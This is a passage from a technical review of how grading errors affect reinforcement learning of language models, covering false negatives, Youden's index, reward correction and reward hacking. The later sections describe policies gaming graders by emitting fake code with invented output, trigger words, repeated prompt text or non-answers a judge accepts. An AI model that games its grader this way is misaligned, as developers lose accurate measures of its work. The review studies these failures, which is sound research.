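### Errors that judges share

A majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each err on 10% of cases, the majority errs on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but still on 10% when they all err on the same cases. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) lists among the known problems with model judges that they can miss an error when they share the weakness that caused it.

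Some of the clearest evidence comes from grading proofs, which is harder than comparing final answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports tests of gpt-oss-120b, a model chosen for being relatively weak, which was allowed to reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On one set of competition proofs, a single verdict couldn't catch any invalid proofs within that limit. Voting over 16 verdicts raised the share caught to 38.4%. Different models can also err in the same direction. *QEDBench* tested seven judges on university-level proofs and found that many gave too much credit to polished proofs with serious mistakes.

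Benchmarks built from cases on which model judges disagree can't measure the judges' shared errors well. If every judge accepts the same wrong answer, the selection procedure discards the case as easy before anyone labels it. A human check for shared errors has to include cases on which all the judges agree.

Judges may also be less reliable on text that models didn't write. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared judges' marks for model-written and student solutions to the same high-school examination problems. The judges' failure rate was 12.8% on the models' solutions and 28.7% on the students'. A school therefore can't rely on agreement figures measured on model-written answers.

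Defenders of model judges reply that a reference answer leaves much less room for shared mistakes than a proof does. They can also combine a judge with an algebra program, whose errors have different causes, as the 149 corrections in AutoVerifier suggest. Their argument is reasonable for scoring a fixed set of responses, but training is a harder test because the policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts, as Huang and colleagues found.

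## What rejecting correct answers does to training

When a grader rejects a correct answer during training, the training method treats the answer as a failure and may make the model less likely to give it. The same mistake on a benchmark lowers the model's score by one question but doesn't change the model.

### Eight rollouts for one question

In GRPO, a rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

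Suppose the policy samples eight rollouts for "Solve 4x = 2". One ends in 1/2, one ends in 0.5, and the other six are wrong. If the grader accepts both correct answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages change if the grader makes mistakes:

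| The grader accepts | Accepted rollouts | Rejected correct rollouts | Wrong rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| both correct answers | +1.73 each | none | −0.58 |
| only 1/2 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| neither | none | 0 | 0 |

If the grader accepts only 1/2, the update discourages 0.5 as strongly as it discourages the wrong answers. The accepted rollout gets a larger advantage because it is the only success in the group, but the two correct rollouts' advantages still add up to only 2.27, compared with 3.46 when the grader accepts both. If the grader rejects both, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the question.

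Hard questions are the most likely to lose their signal completely, because when only one rollout in eight is correct, the signal depends on the grader accepting it. On easy questions, a false negative can create a misleading signal. If all eight rollouts are correct and the grader accepts them all, the advantages are zero, as they should be. If the grader rejects one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, and the update discourages a correct answer.

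### How many rejected answers are correct

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured the problem for Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based grader. They had a small DeepSeek model make four attempts at each of the over 250,000 mathematics problems in the Big-Math-RL-Verified dataset. Prime Verifier rejected about 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer. Two larger language models regraded these, and the team counted a response as a false negative only if both judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses (38.5%) were false negatives. The team checked 200 of them by hand and found one mistake.

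The paper's abstract wrongly describes the figure as a share of all model-generated responses. The model wrote over a million responses, so 87,000 is less than 9% of the total. If nearly all the accepted answers were correct and few responses lacked a box, the grader rejected roughly one correct answer in ten. That fits the recall figures given earlier for rule-based graders in mathematics.

The most common cause of correct answers being rejected was ordinary language in the reference answer or the reply, such as "Any odd number of participants" against "odd". Formatting came next, followed by notation, such as the interval (−∞, −5) against k < −5. Some of the listed differences are debatable, such as 85.71 for 600/7 and 1.3% for 1.27%, which a teacher might reject if the question asked for an exact value.

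Xu and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 5,000 hard questions, with eight rollouts per question and rewards from Prime Verifier. Language models regraded the rollouts and found that Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected about 20% of them on average. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no rollout for 50% of the questions, but only 35% had no correct rollout when regraded. So for about three in ten of the questions with no accepted rollout, the model had found a correct answer but got no reward for it.

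This gap narrowed later in training. But the paper measures efficiency by the share of questions with both accepted and rejected rollouts, which can hide the harm at that stage. If all eight rollouts for a question are correct and the grader wrongly rejects one, the question counts as informative, even though the only difference in reward comes from the grader's error.

### Adding a small model to catch false negatives

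TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. It runs only when Prime Verifier has rejected a response. Its developers trained it on 159,000 examples, half of them correct, with labels from larger language models. Using it added about 6% to the time per training step. A version that reasoned before giving its verdict worked about as well, but training a policy with it took 54 hours instead of 19.

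To test whether the extra rewards helped, Xu and colleagues trained the same two Qwen models with and without TinyV. One of their four benchmarks was their own HardVerify-Math, which has 250 questions on which Prime Verifier had rejected correct answers. A language model graded this benchmark, and Prime Verifier graded the other three.

| Policy and benchmarks | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
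|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of the other three | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average of the other three | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The gains averaged 2.6 and 2.8 points across all four benchmarks and came mostly from HardVerify-Math. The team also chose training questions that had produced false negatives, so the gains would probably be smaller on an ordinary dataset.

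Policies trained on a different set of questions, with answers that are easy to grade, scored lowest on HardVerify-Math, at 53.0% and 55.8%. This supports the earlier concern about selecting questions because they are easy to grade.

The paper also includes a theorem that a policy trained on true rewards changes more at each step than one trained with false negatives. The change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The theorem's stated premises are that true rewards give the policy a higher success rate and that this rate rises at every step. The proof also requires the success rate to less than double between steps, which the paper lists as an assumption but leaves out of the theorem. The proof assumes without saying so that the gap between the two policies' success rates is the same at consecutive steps, and it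 drops two second-derivative terms without explanation. Even if the proof were complete, a larger change in the policy wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

### Random errors and Youden's index

Theories of noisy rewards usually start with random errors. The grader accepts every correct answer with the same probability R, its recall, and every wrong answer with the same probability F, its false-positive rate. The average reward is then R for a correct answer and F for a wrong one. The difference between them is Youden's index:

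J = R − F = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

Let F be the fraction of wrong answers a grader accepts, and J the fraction of correct answers it accepts minus F. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is F + J × (true reward). Subtracting the group's average removes F, and the expected difference between correct and wrong answers is multiplied by J. For a hypothetical grader that accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, J is 0.75. This is exact for versions of GRPO that only subtract the average, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale again.

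Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use J to predict a whole training run. In their simplest model, the policy produces either a correct or a wrong response. If p is the probability of a correct one, it changes over time as

dp/dt = η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. For any p between 0 and 1, everything on the right except J is positive, so J determines the direction:

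- If J is above zero, p rises towards 1.
- If J is zero, p doesn't change on average.
- If J is below zero, p falls towards 0.

Rad and colleagues predict that, with random errors and unlimited training, any grader with J above zero eventually produces a policy that is always right, and the errors only affect how long this takes. They tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs and adding artificial errors to the grading. The model's accuracy improved when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

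The two kinds of error slow learning at different stages because they affect σ differently. The table applies the equation to two graders with the same J of 0.75. One rejects 25% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones, and the other accepts every correct answer and 25% of wrong ones.

| Rollouts that are correct | Speed with only false negatives | Speed with only false positives |
|---|---|---|
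| 1% | 86% | 17% |
| 50% | 77% | 77% |
| 99% | 17% | 86% |

When nearly every rollout is wrong, a perfect grader gives almost all zeros, so the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, is small and dividing by it amplifies each rare success. False positives make the rewards more varied and weaken this amplification, while false negatives leave it mostly intact. When nearly every rollout is correct, the effects of false positives and false negatives are reversed. With a perfect grader or only false positives, the policy's error rate eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is the training time. With any false negatives, it falls only in proportion to 1/t.

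Gupta and Joshi report that at J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for a perfect grader. The equation predicts that false positives slow learning more at such low accuracy, which may explain why they were more harmful in the experiments.

### Limits of the prediction

The equation assumes that the policy sometimes finds a correct answer. If p is 0, it stays at 0, because the grader has no correct answers to reward. In practice, a policy that succeeds once in a million attempts barely improves either.

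Training also has to stop at some point, so a delay can lower the final score. Many developers add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. In Rad and colleagues' model, a policy trained with that penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and longer training wouldn't raise it.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computation can make up for a poor grader. It trained two small Qwen models on GSM8K with artificial grading errors and varied the number of rollouts per question. The gap in accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts. This is evidence that extra rollouts don't make up for a poor grader, but it tests the theory only indirectly, because sampling more rollouts isn't the same as training for longer.

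The choice of policy also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards for some questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% when none were. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the theory predicted only slower learning at that noise level (J = 0.4).

### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows how often the grader errs, the training method can correct for those errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. The paper's example of an error is rejecting 12/36 when the reference answer is 1/3.

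The backward correction replaces the observed reward with (reward − F)/J, an estimate that follows from the formula for the expected reward and is right on average. With R = 0.8 and F = 0.05, an accepted answer gets 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.75 = −0.07. A correct answer then earns 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0. The correction adds more random variation when J is small. If both error rates are 45%, J is 0.1 and the corrected rewards are 5.5 and −4.5, so a single mistaken verdict changes the reward by 10.

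The forward correction uses only the false-negative rate to make the update's direction right on average. For example, if the grader rejects 20% of correct answers, accepted answers get a weight of +0.2 and rejected ones get −0.8, so the weights for correct answers average to zero. The average weight for wrong answers is negative as long as J is positive.

The training method has to apply either correction after normalising the rewards within the group. Otherwise, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the rescaling.

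Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based grader's rejections to a small model. In one test where the grader's false negatives depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real graders, the gains over a rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates from a small labelled sample and also assumes that J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on mathematics. The experiments use one pair of rates for all questions, so they can't account for a grader that handles integers perfectly but rejects most worded answers.

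### Good enough or destructive?

Two papers from spring 2026 seem to disagree about how much grading errors matter. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the small Python tasks in MBPP. With a set probability, they flipped every test result for all 16 rollouts of a question, drawing again each time the question came up. They then measured the policy's average score on 90 other tasks, using the correct test results:

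| Groups flipped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score late in training | 0.890 | 0.884 | 0.884 | 0.870 | 0.806 | 0.355 |

Flipping a fifth of the groups lowered the score by less than a point, although the confidence interval includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

Flipping all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage, so +1.73 becomes −1.73. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one, which still has the right sign. At 50%, the correct and reversed advantages cancel.

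Flipping individual rollouts lowered the final score more than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the score was 0.863 with individual flips and 0.883 with group flips, though the 0.863 comes from only two training runs. Flipping by group keeps or reverses a group's entire ranking, while individual flips mix correct and wrong answers together.

The noise in this experiment was easier to tolerate because Plesner and colleagues never flipped the 0.25-point penalty for a response without a code block. The policy therefore had a reliable incentive to finish its answer in the right format, and some of its improvement may have come from that.

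The experiment also can't show whether false negatives or false positives are worse. Plesner and colleagues varied the two rates independently in a separate test, but with their method of adding errors, swapping the rates produces practically the same distribution of advantages. Accepting most correct answers isn't enough to make a grader useful. When Plesner and colleagues used language models as graders, two of the models had recall above 90%, but the policies trained with them peaked at 0.704 and 0.871.

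Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong reference answers instead. An earlier study had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned well when every reference was one of the model's own wrong answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these references and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original grader had failed to recognise an equivalent form. These false negatives had put correct answers into a dataset meant to contain only wrong ones.

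Zhu and Kang used language models and Math-Verify to find and remove such cases, 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems. Training on the wrong references for these problems gave scores 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no better than rewarding any response with a boxed answer. The average drop in score grew steadily with the share of wrong references, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

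Real mistakes in a text-to-SQL dataset caused similar losses. Researchers corrected 372 of 600 training examples, then trained five large models on both the original and corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples.

The two papers' results are compatible because they studied different kinds of error. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so with 20% of groups flipped, a question seen ten times would get correct rewards about eight times. A wrong reference gives the same wrong reward every time. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, wrong references also rewarded mistakes the model was already inclined to make, so its average reward was 149% higher with them than with correct references.

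Youden's index also shows why the same percentage means different things in the two papers. If half the groups have flipped rewards, R and F are both 0.5, so J is 0. If half the references are wrong, the grader accepts about half the correct answers, but it accepts wrong answers only when they match a wrong reference. If a wrong reference matches 30% of wrong answers, F is 0.15 and J is 0.35. This fits the results at 50%, where Plesner and colleagues' policy collapsed but Zhu and Kang's policies lost only a few points. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison is rough.

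Training can still go the wrong way on some questions without the average J showing it. When a question's reference answer is wrong, R is 0 for that question, so J can't be positive. Zhu and Kang tested Cai and colleagues' forward correction with the true error rate, and it didn't reliably help. A single rate for the whole dataset can't show which references are wrong, so the developer has to find and fix them.

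### Errors that affect a whole group

Rule-based graders often make the same mistake on several rollouts of one question. If the reference answer is "Any odd number of participants", the grader may reject every rollout that answers "odd". Gupta and Joshi cite an analysis by Xin that found a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures in groups of eight rollouts. A correlation of 0 would mean that the errors are independent, and 1 would mean that the grader fails on every rollout in a group or on none. Part of the correlation may reflect the difficulty of the questions.

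Correlated grading errors make it more likely that a question gives no training signal. Suppose two of the eight rollouts are correct and the grader rejects 20% of correct answers. The chance that it rejects both is 4% if the errors are independent, about 12% if their correlation is 0.53, and 20% if the two verdicts always match.

More rollouts help much less when the grader's errors are correlated. If a grader wrongly rejects 20% of correct answers and four of 16 rollouts are correct, it would reject all four only 0.16% of the time if its errors were independent, but 20% of the time if it always treats correct answers to the same question alike.

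A grader that can't process reference answers written in words will reject the same correct answers throughout training. The policy then gets no reward for learning to answer such questions, however often they come up. The whole-group flips in Plesner and colleagues' experiment don't reproduce this problem, because those errors were shared within a group but changed the next time the question came up.

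### Learning the grader's preferred format

When a grader accepts some ways of writing a correct answer and rejects others, the policy can learn which ones pass. Suppose all eight rollouts solve the problem, but only six put the answer in a box and the grader rejects the other two. Each boxed answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each unboxed one gets −1.73. The update makes boxed answers more common, even though all eight were correct.

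Gupta and Joshi describe policies that began to answer in Chinese when trained with a grader that rejected answers in English, and another policy that added `\boxed{}` to its answers so that Math-Verify would accept them. Boxes are harmless and often useful, but an English-speaking user would not want answers in Chinese. If the grader rejects correct answers across a whole subject, no change of format will get them accepted, and the policy's accuracy in that subject stops improving.

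A developer who measures progress with a strict training grader could mistake a change in answer format for better mathematical reasoning. In the earlier Qwen3-8B example, the same training run produced a large gain under a strict grader and a small loss under Math-Verify. The final evaluation therefore needs a different grader that accepts more formats.

It is less clear whether false negatives usually become rarer as the policy adapts. Xu and colleagues report that about half of their training questions had produced at least one false negative by the end of training, and suggest that the policy was trying new formats. But their count is cumulative, so it would rise even if false negatives were becoming rarer.

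Adaptation may also explain why a more accurate grader sometimes improves training only slightly. xVerify is much better than Math-Verify at judging a fixed set of answers, but according to Gupta and Joshi, using it for training rewards improved the policy's score by only 0.8 points. Once a policy writes its answers in a form that Math-Verify can read, a better grader has fewer false negatives to correct.

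## What accepting wrong answers does to training

A false positive rewards a wrong answer, so training makes that answer more likely. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce a kind of wrong answer that the grader regularly accepts. Its reward can then keep rising while its accuracy stalls or falls.

### Random and systematic errors

The random errors in the previous section depend only on whether the answer is correct, so a policy can't learn to trigger them. Systematic errors depend on features of the response, such as its wording, its length or how close its number is to the right one. A policy can learn to trigger these errors, and the false-positive rate then rises during training even though the grader stays the same.

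Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637. A program can compute these sums exactly, so the team always had a correct grader. They added errors to a copy of it, trained policies on the faulty verdicts, and used the correct grader to track real accuracy. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four rollouts per question. The table gives the policies' accuracy on 500 further questions after training:

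| Errors added to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| none | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | delay |
| accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | delay |
| rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delay |
| accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
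| accepts answers within 100% of the right one | 66.9% | 50.8% | plateau |
| accepts any response with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
| accepts any response with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up near the ideal level. In a plateau, it stops well short of that level, and in a collapse, it falls. "Delay" is too mild a word for the effect of some of the random errors. OLMo, trained with a grader that rejected half of its correct answers, was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

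False negatives caused only delays in these runs, even when they were very common. The grader mentioned earlier that rejected answers in English had a false-negative rate near 100% at the start. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo got past the language detector by repeating English words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

### Accepting answers that are close

A grader with a relative tolerance of 10% accepts any answer between about 71.7 and 87.6 when the correct answer is 79.637. Suppose four rollouts answer 79.637, 79.627, 80.637 and 85. A correct grader accepts only the first, giving it an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. The tolerant grader accepts all four, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

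Accepting answers that are close but wrong matters little early in training. Many of the policy's answers are still far off, so the tolerant grader can reward better arithmetic over worse, and accuracy rises. But getting close is easier than getting every digit right, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting nearly all of the remaining wrong answers. Almost every rollout then earned the full reward, and learning stalled with about a third of Qwen's answers and almost half of OLMo's still wrong.

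The theory of random errors would not have predicted this, because it treats Youden's index, J, as fixed. The tolerant grader accepts every correct answer, so J is 1 minus its false-positive rate, and J fell to nearly zero as the policy learned to get close to the correct answer. With random false positives at 50%, J stays at 0.5 throughout training, and a correct answer always earns more on average than a wrong one.

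Tightening the tolerance from 100% to 10% gained only 2.3 points for Qwen and 3.5 for OLMo. The extra strictness probably helps mainly at the start of training, since a policy that can already get within 10% earns the full reward from both graders. Consistent with this, when training started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which already gave nearly correct answers, accuracy eventually fell at every tolerance tested except 0.01%, where it leveled off.

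Training with a tolerance can also make a policy less likely to find the right answer in several attempts. With 16 attempts per question, the untrained OLMo found the right answer at least once for 75.8% of questions, compared with 70.4% for the version trained with the 10% tolerance.

These results apply to questions with an exact answer. If the reference answer is a rounded physical quantity, most replies within 1% of it are correct, so the same rule produces far fewer false positives.

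### A band on one side of the right answer

Egashira and colleagues then kept only the half of the accepted band above the right answer, or only the half below it, so the grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. Its false-positive rate still climbed to nearly 100%, and the policies ended up less accurate than with the full band, with the largest drop for OLMo.

The likely reason is that a one-sided band rewards the policy for aiming at the wrong number. Suppose the policy's answers are spread evenly up to 5% either side of the number it aims for. If the grader accepts answers within 10% on both sides, aiming at the right answer gets them all accepted. If it accepts only answers from 0% to 10% too high, aiming at the right answer gets about half of them accepted, while aiming 5% too high gets them all accepted, so training favours overestimates. The two-sided band stops rewarding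 improvement at some point, but it never favours a shift away from the right answer.

### Why the initial error rate does not predict the outcome

The two word triggers in the table had very different effects, although their rules were otherwise identical. Under the "Certainly" rule, the policies opened with that word and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Under the "python" rule, they stopped doing the arithmetic and instead wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, giving −33.054 for the sum whose answer is 79.637.

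Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's conditional advantage. They compute every response's advantage under the correct grader, then average it over the responses that contain the pattern. If one of four rollouts is correct, and the pattern appears in that rollout and one wrong one, the average is (1.73 − 0.58)/2, or about 0.58. A positive value means responses with the pattern are better than average.

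They then trained about 60 policies, each with a grader that wrongly accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes:

| Phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

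The first and third phrases were about equally common, but training plateaued with one and collapsed with the other. The policy rewarded for "reason step by" learned to repeat the prompt, which contains those words, instead of answering. "Let me verify" was also correlated with worse answers, but it was rare enough that the policy dropped it and learned almost as well as with a correct grader.

The outcome depends on the policy as well as the grader. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never produced "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other policies did it no harm. The outcome also depends on how reliably the trigger earns a false reward. When "python" earned one only 80% of the time, training was very slow but did not collapse completely, and at 50% the policies hardly used the trigger.

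*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models as judges. For each type of wrong answer, it multiplies how often the policy produces it before training by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge accepts one type 90% of the time, but the policy writes it once in 10,000 responses. The judge accepts another type 30% of the time, but the policy writes it once in 50. The second type earns a reward about 67 times as often, so training reinforces it first. Across 12 training runs where the policy exploited the judge, this product correctly predicted the first error to be exploited in all 12, while the judge's false-positive rate alone did so in six. The prediction covers only the first exploit. An error that the judge accepts more often can still take over later if the policy keeps producing it.

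### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Egashira and colleagues designed their errors by hand, but graders in ordinary use have systematic errors too. Huang and colleagues measured several graders on a fixed set of answers, then used some of those graders for training. To measure the graders, they took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets, collected two responses to each question, and had GPT-4o label all 8,000 responses. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a science dataset, and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.93).

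The mathematics figures given earlier, precision of about 99% or more and average recall of 86% to 93%, come from testing three rule-based graders on a strong reasoning model's responses. The simplest grader, which mostly compares strings, averaged 86% recall, and Math-Verify averaged 93%. Recall was lower for stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers can take more complicated forms. As a policy improves, the grader may therefore reject more of its correct answers.

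To recover those answers, the team had a small general model review every answer Math-Verify rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this combination averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when trained with Math-Verify alone, but training took 25.7% longer.

Next, they fine-tuned the general model to judge answers. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, fine-tuning raised its precision from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. It should have been a better source of rewards, but the policies trained with it did worse. These are the best scores from each run, on six mathematics benchmarks for the first two training datasets and a science benchmark for the third:

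| Source of rewards | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| with the general model | 57.3% | not reported | not reported |
| with the team's fine-tuned judge | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| with another fine-tuned judge, general-verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

In the DeepScaleR run, the reward suddenly jumped after about 450 steps, but regrading a sample of the responses with GPT-4o showed that real accuracy was falling. The policy had learned to submit text that didn't answer the question but that the judge accepted. On science questions, reward and accuracy diverged after about 200 steps, and even the best version of the policy scored slightly below the untrained model's 36.4%.

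The judge's accuracy on fixed answers did not reveal this weakness because those answers came from ordinary models attempting the questions, and nothing pushed those models toward the text that the policy later found. Accuracy still matters to some extent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

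A training run without exploitation doesn't prove that the judge is safe. When Huang and colleagues tested judges with deliberately misleading answers, the general model accepted many of them, although no policy had exploited it during training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies were too weak to find such answers. Larger judges were usually harder to mislead. The 72-billion-parameter general model accepted 1.2% of the misleading answers on average, but a model of the same size specialised in mathematics accepted 12.0%.

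Exploitation can also be hard to see. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), language models judged answers to GSM8K questions without training for the task, and policies easily exploited them. The accepted responses were ordinary wrong solutions, so a developer who looked only for strange text would have missed them.

### Weak tests that did little damage

Systematic false positives don't always stop a policy from learning. Zhang studied this question in the experiment that produced the rewarded programs that failed MBPP's added tests. Zhang trained two versions of a small Qwen model on 250 programming tasks, with five runs of 400 steps each. The reward came from MBPP's original tests in one version and from the added tests in the other.

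The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. But on 292 new tasks, graded with added tests, the two versions ended only 0.20 points apart (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Among the rewarded programs, the share that failed the added tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. That share didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models either, although for one of them a four-point rise could easily have gone undetected.

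Training pulled the policy somewhat towards wrong programs. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program failed the added tests, so all the positive advantage went to suspect code. The damage seems to have been limited because exploiting one task's weak tests didn't help on the next task. For example, a missing test for an empty list lets through programs that mishandle empty lists on that task, but the policy has no general trick to learn from it. On the task with the most confirmed errors during training, all 55 wrong programs were different. Untrained models already made most of the same kinds of mistake, so the policy probably wasn't discovering them during training.

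In the cases that ended badly, the policy could get wrong answers accepted on every question with a single habit, such as approximating sums, opening each response with the same word, or submitting the same empty phrase to a judge. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the damage depends mainly on whether the policy can find and reproduce an error, and less on how often the error occurs at the start of training.

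Zhang's result has limits, though. Both versions improved by less than 3 points on new MBPP tasks, so there was little improvement for weak tests to reduce. The models also had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short programs. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that more computation can increase exploitation. On the rule-finding benchmark mentioned earlier, which a model can pass by listing labels, GPT-5-mini did so in 0 answers at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

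### Checking accepted answers independently

A developer who watches only the reward can't tell whether the policy is getting more answers right or exploiting the grader's mistakes. Let p be the share of responses that the grader accepts and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong. If the grader rejects no correct answers, the policy's accuracy is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 50% to 90% during training while q rises from 20% to 60%. The reward almost doubles, but accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

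*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, no analysis of the training record can determine whether the grader has accepted wrong answers. Rewards depend only on what the grader accepts. If half of the accepted answers were wrong, the policy would get the same rewards, make the same updates and sample the same responses as if they were all correct. The record would be identical in both cases, so no monitoring program that uses only the record can distinguish them. The developer needs some other source of information about which answers are correct.

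They also show that exploitation can reinforce itself. The larger the share of accepted responses that are wrong, the more each update favours wrong responses. In a simplified simulation, accuracy fell from the start when half of the accepted responses were initially wrong, rose and then fell when 30% were, and kept improving when 10% were. The initial error rate therefore matters when the errors are otherwise the same, but developers can't rely on it to compare graders whose errors have different patterns.

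In one test, a small language model had to replace digits in a sequence, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% were correct.

The team then checked some accepted responses against the true answer and added a correction that makes the wrong ones less likely. The correction removes any part of the update that would change how fast overall acceptance grows, so that suppressing wrong answers doesn't slow learning. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. The audits were always correct, and the task had one obvious exploit. Human or model auditors would make some errors, and Moya and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate labels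 can weaken the correction.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty grader with the correct one at regular intervals. When they used the correct grader once every ten steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Under the "python" rule, preventing collapse required the correct grader on every second step. The policies usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Because the faulty grader then accepted every answer, its steps were uninformative, and the policies learned from the steps with the correct grader.

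Some tasks allow a second check that needs no auditor. In Helff and colleagues' benchmark, the model sees descriptions of trains and must find a rule for which ones go east. Renaming the trains doesn't affect a rule such as "trains with a red car go east", but it makes "train0 goes east" wrong. The researchers therefore graded each answer again on a renamed copy of the task. They trained two identical models, rewarding one by the original check and the other by the check on the renamed copy. The first model increasingly gave answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one, while the second model's gap between the two checks stayed close to zero. The method closes this loophole, but it works only when a task can be changed in a way that should leave a correct answer correct.

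Independent checks can also make errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of open-ended writing in which policies trained with reasoning judges also learned to mislead the stronger judge meant to measure their real quality. Exact computation or human review of a sample is safer than a second language model, which may share the first one's errors.

### Repairing the tests

Zhang's experiment also shows that developers can find many weak tests before training. For each task, Zhang sampled 16 programs from the untrained model and measured how many of the programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives among rewarded programs during training. On the tasks the measure flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

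The problem was concentrated in a few tasks, and Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst of the 250 test suites would remove about half of the false positives. Some of those repairs would be fixes to the added tests, which also reject correct programs. Better tests had almost no effect on the policy's final ability in this experiment, so their main benefit was a more accurate reward figure.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching more actively, by having a program generate many responses and look for wrong ones that the grader accepts. This can find errors that the untrained model rarely makes, which Zhang's 16 samples would miss. The paper also proposes tracking the difference between the average reward and the accuracy under a stricter grader.

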